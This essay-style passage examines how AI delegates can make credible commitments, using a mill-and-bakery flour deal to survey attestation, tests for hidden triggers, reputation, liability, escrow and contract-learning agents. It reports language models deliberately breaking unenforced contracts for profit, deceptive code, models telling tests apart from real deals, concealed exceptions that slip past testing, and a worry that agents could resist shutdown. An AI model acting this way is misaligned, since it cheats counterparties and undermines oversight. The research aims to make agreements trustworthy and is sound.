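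The bakery can identify the running model through attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a particular program is running on a particular machine. Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key. The bakery compares this fingerprint with that of the model it has examined. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, consider this practical for large language models, and cite a finding that such protection reduces performance by at most 7% on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

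Secure hardware can leak the information it protects. Schlegel and Sun list attacks from 2016 to 2018 that inferred this information from a processor's cache timing, speculative execution, or memory access patterns. Careful programming prevents some of these leaks, and a technique called oblivious RAM hides the memory access patterns. A leak of the signing key would be the most damaging to a commitment, because anyone who had the key could attest to a program that was not running. The mill has a motive to look for such a leak, and plenty of opportunity if the machine is in its own building. Moving the machine to a third party reduces this risk, but both firms must then trust the third party as well as the chip's manufacturer.

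A cryptographic proof of inference can show which model produced an output without relying on trusted hardware. The mill publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights in advance, then attaches to each output a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced it from a stated input. The bakery can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large networks. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* uses a different kind of proof, which shows that an action respects the contract, regardless of what produced the action.

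Attestation and proofs of inference can show the bakery exactly which model it faces, but not whether that model will cheat. Schlegel and Sun note that modifying code after inspection can undermine agreements between programs. The bakery therefore needs evidence when the firms sign and fresh evidence when the delegate decides about the delivery.

### A promise to forget

Knowing which program an agent is running may be almost enough to check one kind of promise, a promise to forget something it has learned. Schlegel and Sun model this commitment as an imaginary pill that a player may take in view of the other players. The pill makes him unable to tell apart situations he could previously distinguish. For an AI agent, a trusted execution environment can serve as the pill by deleting the information and attesting to the program that deletes it.

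Suppose the mill offers to sell the bakery a recipe for baking with cheaper flour, at a price of 6. Half of such recipes work. A recipe that works is worth 10 to the bakery and one that fails is worth nothing, so an unseen recipe is worth 5 on average, and the bakery will not buy it. But the mill will not show the recipe first, because a bakery that has read it no longer needs to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

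A delegate that can forget solves the problem. It reads the recipe inside the protected environment and buys the recipe if it works, which leaves the bakery with a gain of 4. Otherwise, the delegate deletes what it read. The mill can safely show the recipe as long as only the decision and, after a purchase, the recipe leave the environment. Schlegel and Sun suggest that several instances of a language model could check one another's reasoning for leaks. They also describe a use for forgetting in bargaining, where an agent that forgets past offers cannot hold out for the sake of a reputation for toughness.

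A delegate may need considerable competence to judge a recipe but hardly any to delete one. The commitment comes from the delegate's environment, so a broadly capable delegate can make it without anyone understanding how it thinks. This works because the environment controls the data the promise is about. The same hardware could not enforce a promise about the mill's flour, which is in a warehouse.

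### Evidence about training and behaviour

Leskelä's single-bargain delegate depends on evidence about how it was trained. In the simplest case, the bakery could obtain the training data, program and random starting point, repeat the training, and compare the results. It would need the same starting point because, as Lin and colleagues note, a different one may produce very different weights. Repeating the training would be expensive for a large model. Leskelä also mentions methods that trace a model's decisions back to features of its training data, but expects that applying similar methods to advanced systems would be laborious.

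Even a complete record of the training shows only which behaviour the mill rewarded, and the delegate may have learned something different. A delegate that earned its commission on thousands of ordinary orders may have learned to deliver every order the bakery has paid for, or only those that look ordinary. Both rules produce the same results throughout training, but under the second the delegate would not deliver an unusually valuable order.

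The bakery can look for such differences by testing. A reader of *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggested that two neural networks with access to each other's code could place each other in hypothetical situations, including opportunities for betrayal, and observe how the other behaves. This is close to Oesterheld's program, and it does not require either network to interpret the other's weights.

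If the delegate delivers in all 300 randomly chosen test cases, the bakery can be about 95% confident that it cheats in fewer than 1% of cases of that kind. The bakery learns little about other kinds of cases. Duclaux and colleagues point out that when a player sees only how a program behaves on a set of test inputs, the program's owner can change its behavior on every other input without being detected. Tests therefore deter cheating only if the delegate cannot distinguish the real deal from a test. In Oesterheld's game it cannot, because a program receives the same input in a simulation as in the game. A neural network may detect a test because the order has an implausible address or because no money has reached the mill's account.

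### Language models as readers and writers of programs

A principal can avoid some of these difficulties by having a language model write an ordinary program and letting that program act. The other side then needs to understand only the program, not the model that wrote it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read such programs. They gave each model 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They checked the answers by running the programs. OpenAI's o4-mini, the most accurate model, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. It scored 88.0% when the researchers removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names with meaningless labels, and 84.2% when they scrambled nearly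 all the names in the code. It was therefore mostly following the programs' logic rather than recognising famous strategies by name.

Other models' accuracy depended heavily on how the researchers prompted them. Mistral Small correctly judged 40.2% of the original programs when it answered directly and 79.7% when it reasoned step by step. As a group, the models made more mistakes with programs that act partly at random. The test is also an incomplete guide for a trading partner, because the people who wrote these strategies were not trying to mislead a reader, and a program that never cheats an unconditional cooperator may still cheat someone else.

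In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write the programs. Each agent submitted a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the flour deal. The agents then saw each other's code and the results, and wrote new programs. They did this ten times in each of ten runs. While playing, a program could also read its opponent's current code. The researchers told some agents only to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped, including misleading code.

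The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other two types. In simulations where the more successful types spread, either a cooperative or a deceptive population could be stable. But in a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types.

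These results are only weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten contests and much less afterwards, as the agents began relying on past results. The dilemma was repeated, so a rule such as tit for tat could encourage cooperation without reading any code. Each program also bound its author for only ten rounds.

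Lin and colleagues gave o4-mini the source code of another player's program and asked it to write the best reply, then used test results and scores to improve the reply. In three games where each player chooses one of three actions, the programs reached the best joint result almost immediately. In a harder task, where two agents must collect food together on a grid, results fluctuated and average performance fell in the later stages.

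The players in all four tasks had shared interests, so none of them could gain by cheating. Lin and colleagues justify full disclosure of a player's policy mainly for cooperative settings, where nobody has a reason to deceive. Their procedure also differs from commitment because each player rewrites its program after reading the other's. A mill able to do this would wait until the bakery's program had paid, then rewrite its own program to keep the flour.

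### Whether narrow delegates are easier to trust

A delegate that receives little information can be tested on every possible input. Suppose a mill's delegate receives ten yes-or-no facts about a bakery's order and decides whether to deliver. The bakery can try all 1,024 combinations and learn exactly what the delegate will do in each. With 40 such facts there are about a trillion combinations, and if the delegate reads free text there is no practical limit. The difficulty of testing depends on how much information reaches the delegate, not on how capable it is. A very capable network with the same ten inputs would be just as easy to test, provided it had no memory, randomness or other source of information.

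Leskelä also discusses the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that many different models can often predict equally well from the same data, so at least one of them is likely to be easy to understand. Leskelä suspects that this argument does not apply well to general intelligence, especially when agents compete and computing power is costly. Her doubt is a reason to prefer a narrow delegate, since a simple, readable program is more likely to exist for releasing flour than for running a mill.

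But even a small network can be hard to understand. Leskelä's example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Researchers have mapped their connections but still understand little about how they produce the worm's behaviour. The reader who was more optimistic about checking neural networks questioned the comparison because, as far as they knew, nobody has the worm's equivalent of a network's weights. The bakery would be in a better position than these researchers if it had a copy of the mill's delegate, because it could run the copy as often as it liked.

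That reader also thought that examining an advanced neural network may be easier than hiding intentions in one. Leskelä treats which is easier as a fundamental open question. The examiner can repeat tests and look inside the network, while the mill has to fix the weights before it knows what the tests will be. But the mill needs only one hidden exception. If its delegate withholds the flour only for one particular twelve-digit order number, a billion random tests have a one in a thousand chance of finding the exception. The bakery could insist that the delegate never see order numbers, so that nothing could trigger this exception. Restricting the inputs may therefore increase trust more than further testing would.

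This precaution does not remove Leskelä's worry that an agent could misuse a trustworthy module. She adds that an agent could secretly change its surroundings before letting others inspect it. Even with an honest delegate, the mill could empty the warehouse the night before the inspection or falsely tell the delegate that the flour is out of stock. The delegate would correctly decide not to deliver, and the bakery could find the fault only by checking the warehouse.

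## Agreements that only reputation or the law protects

Even if the bakery cannot inspect the mill's delegate or warehouse, it can rely on the mill's promise when breaking it would cost the mill more than the mill would gain. Other buyers may stop trading with the mill, or a court may order it to pay. If neither is likely, the bakery depends on what the delegate chooses to do once it has the money.

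*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) measured what capable delegates do in that position. In its test suite, ContractSim, two AI agents negotiate a supply contract in ordinary language and then carry it out. Nothing enforces the contract, and after signing the agents cannot talk, renegotiate or claim a refund.

### A catering contract with no enforcer

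In the main version, a customer with a budget of $200 orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even-numbered weeks. In the harder settings, ingredient prices vary, part of each ingredient order goes missing, and stored ingredients spoil.

The language models Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles. The researchers generated 180 contracts for the models to carry out, so that they could study keeping a contract separately from negotiating a good one. These covered six settings, five levels of difficulty and six combinations of clauses about what happens if a delivery falls short.

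The models' partners were simple programs that served as rational baselines. One keeps the contract whenever it can. Another, the conditional complier, keeps it until the other side breaks it, then stops paying or delivering. A third, the exploiter, never pays or delivers. When a complying program plays the caterer, it picks the most profitable ingredient order that leaves at least a 95% chance of fulfilling the contract. There were 4,860 games in total, including those between programs.

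The table shows how often each player broke a contract when the other party, a conditional complier, had not broken it first. It also shows how many of the breaches that the researchers could classify were deliberate.

| | Breaches as customer | Deliberate | Breaches as caterer | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% of games | 90% | 42% of games | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
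| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Conditional complier | 0% | – | 3% | – |

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment, which was due after the final delivery. It kept to the contract in 83% of payment weeks but broke it at some point in 90% of games. It ended with money and food worth about $366 on average, compared with $344 for the conditional complier in the same role.

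One of the test contracts shows when each side is tempted to break it. The customer owes $180 for five equal deliveries, in payments of $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. By the time the last payment is due, the caterer has delivered all the food and has nothing left to withhold, so the customer can save $6 by skipping it. The caterer has a stronger temptation much earlier. After the second payment, it has received $130 and made one delivery. The other four deliveries would cost it about $96 in ingredients at average prices, and more once some go missing, but would bring in only another $50. A caterer that cares only about profit would stop there. In one game that Sajja and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 5 similarly delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its costs, then broke the contract on purpose.

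### Unable or unwilling

A delegate may break a contract because it cannot keep it or because it prefers not to. In ContractSim, breaches depended little on how hard the contracts were to fulfill. In the settings with random prices and losses, the models broke contracts about as often when a caterer that planned well had a 95% chance of fulfilling them as when it had a 55% chance. Neither clauses that excused some shortfalls nor a sentence in the prompt advising the models to plan ahead helped.

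To produce the "deliberate" figures in the table, Claude Opus 5.5 read the models' written reasoning and classified each model's first breach in a game as a choice to underperform for profit, a planning failure, or a misreading of the terms. It found no planning failures among the customers, whose only task was to pay. But about two thirds of Gemini 3.6 Flash's 29 breaches as a caterer were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash. Sajja and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. A single model assigned the labels in one pass, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

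Either way, the partner loses the food or the money, but the remedies differ. Greater competence would probably have made Gemini 3.6 Flash run out of ingredients less often, but it would not have made GPT-5.6 Sol pay its last bill, because GPT-5.6 Sol could already make payments and had found that it earned more by not paying.

The models also protected themselves competently. When the exploiter broke a contract, they stopped cooperating in at least 89.5% of the games where they had the chance. Some were slow to stop. As a caterer, Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 on average before it stopped buying ingredients for a customer that never paid.

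The models were worse at designing contracts than at noticing when breaking one would be profitable. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but in one setting with high uncertainty, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that on average left both sides better off than no deal. A simple program could find such contracts in that setting by gradually lowering its demands. None of the models' contracts included a clause for shortfalls unless the researchers suggested it.

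*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, whereas human agents more often lack the right motive. Gemini 3.6 Flash, as a caterer, fits this description of AI agents, but the customers do not.

### What the models' instructions said

The models' motive came largely from their prompts. The customer's prompt read "Your priority is maximizing your private utility", and the caterer's gave the same priority to profit. Both prompts included the full contract, but neither instructed the model to keep it. The model also hadn't made the promise itself, because each game used a fresh agent that was told it had negotiated the contract but saw no record of the talks. The breach rates therefore show how these models act for a principal who asks for the highest gain and doesn't mention honouring agreements.

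In one version of the prompt, the researchers then told the model to avoid breaking the contract unless the other side did so first, and to plan ahead so that it would never have to. In another, they told it that the game was repeated and that it might lose future contracts with the same partner if it broke this one. These instructions cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. With both in place, the customers' earnings fell towards those of the conditional complier and the caterers' earnings fell well below them, which showed that much of the models' earlier advantage had come from cheating.

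So the models were able to keep most of these contracts all along. But this ability does not make their promises credible, because the caterer cannot see the customer's prompt. A customer's principal earns more by leaving out the extra sentence, just as the mill's owner would gain by secretly cancelling her delegate's commission. The caterer can work this out, so it has little reason to believe a claim that the sentence is there.

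Sajja and colleagues also describe a "resolute" agent, which would not need an outside enforcer. It chooses a plan before the deal and follows it even when it would later gain by breaking it. If the other side can see the plan, the agent's best plan is to comply, since nobody would sign a contract with an agent that openly plans to take the money and deliver nothing.

This reasoning does not rule out small breaches. A caterer that expects to lose the last $6 of $180 may still sign because it prefers that contract to none. It also cannot retaliate afterwards, because it has already delivered everything. Sajja and colleagues conclude that agents would still need outside incentives, such as repeated dealings, to keep their contracts in full.

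### When repeated dealings are enough

Suppose the mill and the bakery expect to make the same flour deal repeatedly. The bakery pays in advance as long as the mill has always delivered. If the mill fails to deliver even once, the bakery never pays in advance again, and each firm earns 1 from every later round.

Let *w* be the weight the mill gives to its next deal compared with the present one. The weight is lower if the mill is impatient, or if there may be no next deal. A mill that always delivers can expect 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *w*). A mill that keeps the flour this time gets 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Delivering is at least as good when

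*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The mill delivers if it gives the next deal at least half the weight of this one. The bakery's threat is also credible, because the bakery does not want to pay a mill that it expects to cheat. This works even if the two firms never deal again, as long as other buyers can see the mill's record and respond in the same way.

This arrangement requires little competence. The bakery, or whoever keeps the record, only has to notice a breach and remember it. If it notices only half of the breaches, the mill must give the next deal a weight of at least two thirds. A slightly poorer grade of flour may be harder to notice than a missing lorry.

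The calculation also assumes that neither firm knows which deal will be the last. If both know they will trade exactly ten times, the mill has nothing to lose by cheating on the tenth deal, so the bakery won't pay in advance for it, whatever happened before. The mill then has nothing to lose by cheating on the ninth deal either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier deal, back to the first.

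Reputation also fails when one deal is much larger than those that follow it. Suppose the mill values each deal at 0.9 times the one before. If it breaches, it loses 2 in every later round, which adds up to 2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 18. It gains only 2 by cheating on an ordinary order, so it delivers. But if the bakery places one order ten times as large, with payoffs ten times as high, the mill gains 20 by keeping the flour, so it does better to cheat even if it has delivered faithfully for years.

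Leskelä doubts that repeated dealings would make powerful AI systems trustworthy. If the stakes rise over time, most agents will behave honestly while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later, so an honest record is weak evidence of what they will do once the stakes are high. In a contest for expansion, the largest prize may also be the chance to eliminate the other players, which would leave the winner with no future dealings to protect.

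A comment on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* replies that if honesty in small matters were such weak evidence, fewer dishonest agents would bother with it, which would make it stronger evidence again. It adds that agents who deal with each other early on can arrange for many small dealings, rather than a few large ones, to decide the important outcomes.

In the flour deal, the firms can apply this second reply by dividing the large order into ten ordinary ones, each with its own payment and delivery. The mill then never gains more than 2 by cheating, and it risks at least 18 of future trade, provided that ordinary orders continue afterwards. Splitting the order requires extra lorry trips and paperwork.

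The schedule of payments matters as much as their number. The catering contract has six payments, but the first two total $130 of the $180, so the caterer is soon tempted to stop. Smaller early payments would reduce that temptation, but the caterer would then need more of its own money to buy ingredients. Some deals, such as the sale of the mill itself, cannot be divided at all.

### Whose reputation is at stake

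So far the mill has been a firm with one name and a long future. An AI delegate may have neither. Its principal can run many copies at once, and can shut one down after a breach and start another under a new name, so that retaliation against the old name does not harm the principal.

Buyers could respond by making newcomers wait. With the same weight of 0.9, a mill that has to sit out one round after each breach loses 1.8, less than the 2 it gained. If it has to sit out two rounds, it loses about 3.4, which is enough to deter it from cheating on an ordinary order. But honest newcomers would also have to wait, and a dishonest mill could register a dozen spare names in advance so that the wait is over by the time it needs them.

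Even a delegate with a permanent name may not respond to a loss of reputation. Kolt notes that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or imprisonment would deter them, and social stigma may not affect them either. Ending the relationship is the mildest sanction, but it can be expensive when important work depends on the agent, and the agent might resist. A developer could give the delegate an interest in its own money or survival, but Kolt warns that the delegate might then put its own interests before its principal's or resist being shut down.

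The name of the underlying model is also an unreliable guide to whether an agent will keep an agreement. The three models in ContractSim broke contracts in up to 90% of games under one prompt and in no more than about 13% under others. A caterer that knows only that it is dealing with GPT-5.6 Sol does not know which rate to expect. The developer could make the name more informative by training the model to keep agreements regardless of the prompt, but Sajja and colleagues write that it remains unclear how to do this.

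Reputation therefore works better when it attaches to the principal, who writes the prompt and loses future trade if the delegate breaks an agreement. The bakery needs a reliable way to tell which principal a delegate works for, and the principal must be hard to replace with a new company. A milling company with a factory and regular customers meets this second condition, but a company registered last week may not. The principal must also convey its concern for its reputation to the delegate. In ContractSim, a single sentence about future contracts was enough to change the models' behaviour, although no future contracts existed.

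### Holding the principal liable

A court can protect a deal even when the two firms will never trade again. If the mill keeps the flour, the bakery gets 0 instead of the 3 it was promised. If a court then orders the mill to pay that 3 as compensation, the mill ends up with 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 it would have earned by delivering. The mill therefore delivers, provided it has assets the court can reach and expects the bakery to sue and win.

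For this, the mill's delegate only has to make an agreement that binds the mill. It needs no power of its own and doesn't have to care about money or its reputation. As long as the law treats the delegate's agreement as the mill's, the bakery can bring its claim against the mill without anyone deciding whether an AI system is a legal person, a question legal scholars have debated since at least 1992.

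The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the United Nations' trade law commission adopted in 2024, is a template for national laws and takes effect only where a state enacts it. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because an automated system made it and no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes the system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

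A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached a similar result under ordinary law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had told a bereaved passenger that it was possible to claim a reduced fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what the chatbot said, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. The case is a limited guide to AI delegates because it concerned misleading information, not a broken contract, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But it suggests that a firm cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its software.

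Harder cases remain unsettled in 2026. Kolt asks what implicit limits apply to an agent told only to make money, whether it may pass work on to other agents, and who should be liable when it causes harm. He argues that clear liability will require new legal and technical infrastructure. If the mill's delegate promises flour at half the usual price, against the mill's private instructions, a court might have to decide whether the bakery could reasonably have believed the mill had authorised the offer. No simple program could settle that from the text of the contract, because the answer depends on what is normal in the flour trade and what each side knew.

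The court thus supplies the general competence that Leskelä thought enforcement would require, and the delegate can remain narrow. But going to court is slow and expensive. The passenger in the Air Canada case bought the tickets in November 2022 and received the decision in February 2024. A caterer is unlikely to sue over the last $6 of a contract, and a principal whose delegates make thousands of such contracts could keep a lot of money by withholding such sums. Kolt adds that agents working at great speed and scale are costly to monitor, so some victims may never discover the breach.

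Legal protection therefore fails on small orders, whereas reputation fails on large ones. Suppose a lawsuit costs the bakery 20 and it has a 90% chance of winning. It could expect to recover only 2.7 on an ordinary order, so it would sue only if the order were at least about seven and a half times the ordinary size. With a weight of 0.9 on the next deal, reputation alone protects orders up to nine times the ordinary size, so the law and reputation together protect every order. If a lawsuit cost 40, however, the bakery would sue only over orders at least about 15 times the ordinary size, and neither the law nor reputation would protect orders between nine and 15 times that size.

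The bakery could close this gap by splitting its order into smaller ones, or by having a machine hold the payment until the flour arrives. AI systems too powerful for any court to control might also be able to use either method. Leskelä considers a central power that would punish such systems for breaking their agreements, as the police and courts punish people. She leaves it aside because a world with such a power would no longer be one where several systems compete and none dominates.

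## Agreements carried out or blocked by a machine

Some flour orders are too large for reputation to protect but too small to justify a lawsuit. For these, the bakery and the mill can have a program hold the bakery's money until the flour arrives. A bank could run this program as an escrow service, or the firms could use a smart contract on a blockchain, a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) consider smart contracts most suitable for supply chains and financial services.

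### From deposit to release or refund

Suppose ten tonnes of flour cost €4,000. The exchange could run as follows:

1. Both firms approve the terms. The program will pay the mill €4,000 if a named warehouse signs a receipt for ten tonnes before noon on Friday, and will otherwise refund the bakery.
2. On Monday, the bakery deposits the €4,000. The mill can see the deposit, and can see that the program gives the bakery no way to withdraw it early.
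3. On Wednesday, the mill's lorry unloads. The warehouse weighs the flour and sends the program a digitally signed receipt.
4. The program checks the signature, the order number, the weight and the time, and then pays the mill.
5. If no valid receipt arrives by noon on Friday, the program returns the money to the bakery.

Neither firm has to trust the other's delegate. Once the bakery has made its deposit, the mill earns 3 by delivering and 1 by keeping its flour, because it cannot get the money without a receipt. The bakery can foresee that the mill will deliver, so it makes the deposit and earns 3 instead of 1, less the small cost of tying up its money for a few days.

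The enforcing program just has to read a balance and a clock, check a signature and compare a few numbers, while the warehouse finds out whether flour arrived. But a valid signature only shows who sent the receipt. As Ciliberto and colleagues point out, authenticating a report does not make it true, a problem that also affects oracles, the services that supply smart contracts with facts from outside the blockchain. If the warehouse signed for flour that never came, the mill would earn 5 instead of 3, so it would be willing to pay up to 2 for a false receipt. The escrow is reliable only if the warehouse would lose more than 2 by lying.

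The program also applies its terms exactly, even when the result is absurd. Suppose the lorry unloads at 11:50 on Friday and the warehouse signs at 12:10. The program refunds the bakery, which now has both the flour and the money. A dishonest bakery might pay the warehouse to sign late. The firms can prevent this by having the warehouse issue a digital title to the flour on the same ledger. The program can then swap the title for the money in a single step, so neither firm ever holds both. The bakery still depends on the warehouse to hand over the flour to whoever holds the title.

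### Contracts between learning agents

Computer scientists working on multi-agent reinforcement learning have studied how agents use contracts when enforcement never fails. In this kind of learning, several programs share a simulated environment, and each learns by trial and error to increase its own reward.

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let agents sign contracts that move reward between them, depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, and any other can veto it. If everyone accepts, the environment makes the transfers automatically. The agents can still choose any action, but there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because the penalty for an action is already part of the reward for taking it.

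In the flour deal, the firms could agree that whoever cheats pays the other 2.5. If both cheat, the payments cancel out. The table lists the bakery's gain first.

| | Mill delivers | Mill keeps the flour |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery pays | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Bakery does not pay | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Each firm now does better by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does. Both will sign, because they expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

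Contracts of this kind can also reward an agent for work it would never do for its own benefit. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish agents leave the river dirty. An agent that wants apples can offer another agent some of its reward for each polluted square the other cleans, and both can gain. A contract that only required one agent to clean would not help, since that agent would refuse to sign.

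Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts and every agent sees the full state of the game, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. (In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own plan at any point in the game.) The agent proposing the contract can write it to penalise every departure from the best joint plan, and the others will accept it if they are no worse off than without a contract.

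The proposer also keeps the entire gain. In the flour deal, the two firms earn 6 together if they cooperate, and the bakery can expect only 1 if it refuses to sign. The mill could propose the contract above and demand another 2 for signing it. The bakery would end up with 1 and the mill with 5, which is what the mill would have gained by cheating.

The enforcer has to know who departed from the plan. For this, it generally needs a record of the states and every agent's actions. If each possible departure affects later states in a distinct way, the record of states is enough. A simulator has all this information, but an enforcer in the flour trade would have to collect it.

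Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games, including Cleanup and simulations of traffic and of a shared harvest. They report that in complex games such as Cleanup and Harvest, after a fixed amount of training, agents using their method earned a total about as high as, or higher than, that of a single controller choosing everyone's actions.

A simpler contract can work without a separate penalty for each action. Willis and colleagues studied agents that agree, before the game begins, to give each other a fixed share of everything they earn. In the flour deal, each firm would keep a share *s* of its earnings and give the rest to the other. The mill would still get 3 if both cooperated, but only 5*s* if it cheated a bakery that had paid. It would therefore prefer to deliver if *s* were below 0.6, which means each firm would have to give away more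 than 40% of its earnings. The enforcer would need to know what each firm had earned, which the firms might try to hide, but not who had cheated.

### Plans that bind only if everyone agrees

A firm may want to commit only if the other does. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral devices, which one party can use alone, from multilateral ones, which take effect only when several parties consent. They suggest that conditional commitments are usually harder to make unilaterally, because a party must bind itself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. They also suggest that most conditional devices in society may be multilateral.

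*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Markov Commitment Games, which give learning agents such a device. In each round, every agent first proposes an action for itself. All the agents then see the proposals, and each decides whether to commit to the combined plan. If every agent commits, the environment carries out the plan. If any agent declines, all of them choose their actions freely.

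Suppose the bakery proposes to pay and the mill proposes to deliver. If both commit, each earns 3. If either refuses, both are free to cheat and each earns 1, so neither gains by refusing. The mill can't trick the bakery by proposing to keep the flour, because the bakery would see the proposal and decline. But the device does not guarantee cooperation. If each firm expects the other to propose cheating, neither can do better alone, so mutual cheating remains an equilibrium.

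Zhu and colleagues therefore also designed a training method in which each agent learns how its proposals affect the others' willingness to commit. The agent uses either the others' actual decision rules or its own estimates of them. An optional addition penalises proposals that would leave any agent worse off than it would be without an agreement.

In a prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. When the joint commitment failed, their probability of cooperating fell to zero, so the cooperation came entirely from the device. Agents that learned independently, without a device, ended up cheating each other. Agents trained with Christoffersen and colleagues' method also cheated each other, and they did not find a contract that everyone would accept. Zhu and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of a hand-crafted set of contracts for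 that game. Learning agents may therefore fall short of what an optimality theorem guarantees, since they still have to find the right contract.

Some agreements are worthwhile only if they cover several rounds. In another of the games, an agent that gives way loses 1 while the other gains 2, and both get nothing if neither gives way or both do, so no single-round agreement can benefit both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, and each gained 1 over every two rounds. In a further game, where agents contribute to a shared fund, groups of two, three, five and ten reached agreement more than 99% of the time when training included the optional penalty.

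The device needs almost no competence. It collects a yes or no from each agent and, if all say yes, replaces their free choices with the actions they proposed. It can do this only because it completely controls the simulated world. The experiments are therefore evidence that selfish agents can learn to use perfect enforcement, but they don't show how anyone could provide it outside a simulation.

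### Settling a dispute by checking one step

An enforcer with limited computing power can still settle a dispute about a long calculation. Suppose the mill owes the bakery a rebate at the end of the year, and calculating the rebate takes about a million steps of arithmetic on the year's orders and wheat prices. The mill's delegate arrives at €1,200 and the bakery's at €1,900. The enforcer is a smart contract, and repeating the whole calculation on it is impractical because many computers have to execute every step.

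The referee can make the two delegates narrow down their disagreement. They agree on the program and the data, and therefore on where the calculation starts, but not on where it ends. Each delegate submits a fingerprint of the calculation at its halfway point. A fingerprint is a short code computed from all the numbers in memory, and different contents almost never produce the same one. If the two fingerprints match, the disagreement must begin in the second half of the calculation; otherwise, it must begin in the first. The delegates then repeat the comparison at the middle of the disputed half.

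Each round halves the number of disputed steps, so after 20 rounds a dispute over 1,048,576 steps is down to one, such as multiplying a price by a weight. The delegates agree on the numbers before this step but disagree on the result. They give the referee the few numbers the step uses, and the referee checks these against the fingerprint both delegates have accepted. It then does the multiplication and rules against whichever delegate got it wrong.

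An honest delegate always wins this procedure if it answers on time. It reports only correct fingerprints, so any state that both sides accept is correct, and the referee's own result for the disputed step will match the honest delegate's. A dishonest delegate must make a false claim about some step, and the procedure leads to such a claim. To prevent stalling, the referee can set a deadline for every answer and rule against a delegate that misses it. It can also take a deposit from each side at the start, which the loser forfeits.

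Some blockchain systems use this method to check transactions that they process outside the main ledger. The method requires at least one party who can do the full calculation and will object to a false result. If the bakery never checks the mill's figure, the mill's €1,200 stands. The method also works only when the same program and data always give the same result. It can't settle whether the wheat prices were right or whether a lorry arrived.

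### The travel contract

Narrowing a dispute happens after somebody has acted, which is too late for some breaches. If a travel agency's agent emails a family's passport to a stranger, no referee can undo the disclosure. *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, an October 2026 preprint, proposes a system that checks each action before it happens.

In its main example, a family hires an agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The family cannot inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a contract with three clauses that must hold at every moment:

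- The agent may commit at most €2,000 of the family's money, including fees.
- It may send the passport only to the designated consulate.
- It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The agency's €300 fee is in escrow, separate from the travel budget. The agency receives it once all three nights have confirmed bookings and the consulate has granted the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the family gets the €300 back.

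The agent works inside the Airlock, an isolated environment whose software anyone can read. Before signing, both sides use attestation to confirm that the machine is running that software. The Airlock holds the escrow and the passport, and the agent can affect the outside world only by calling the tools listed in the contract, which let it obtain a hotel rating, book a room, download email, send the passport and claim the fee. It can send the passport without seeing its contents.

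### A proof before every action

Suppose the agent wants to book the Hotel Aurora for the first night, for up to €900. It has not yet spent anything, and the hotel has a recorded rating of 8. The agent submits the booking request with a proof, a mathematical argument in a formal language that a computer can check line by line.

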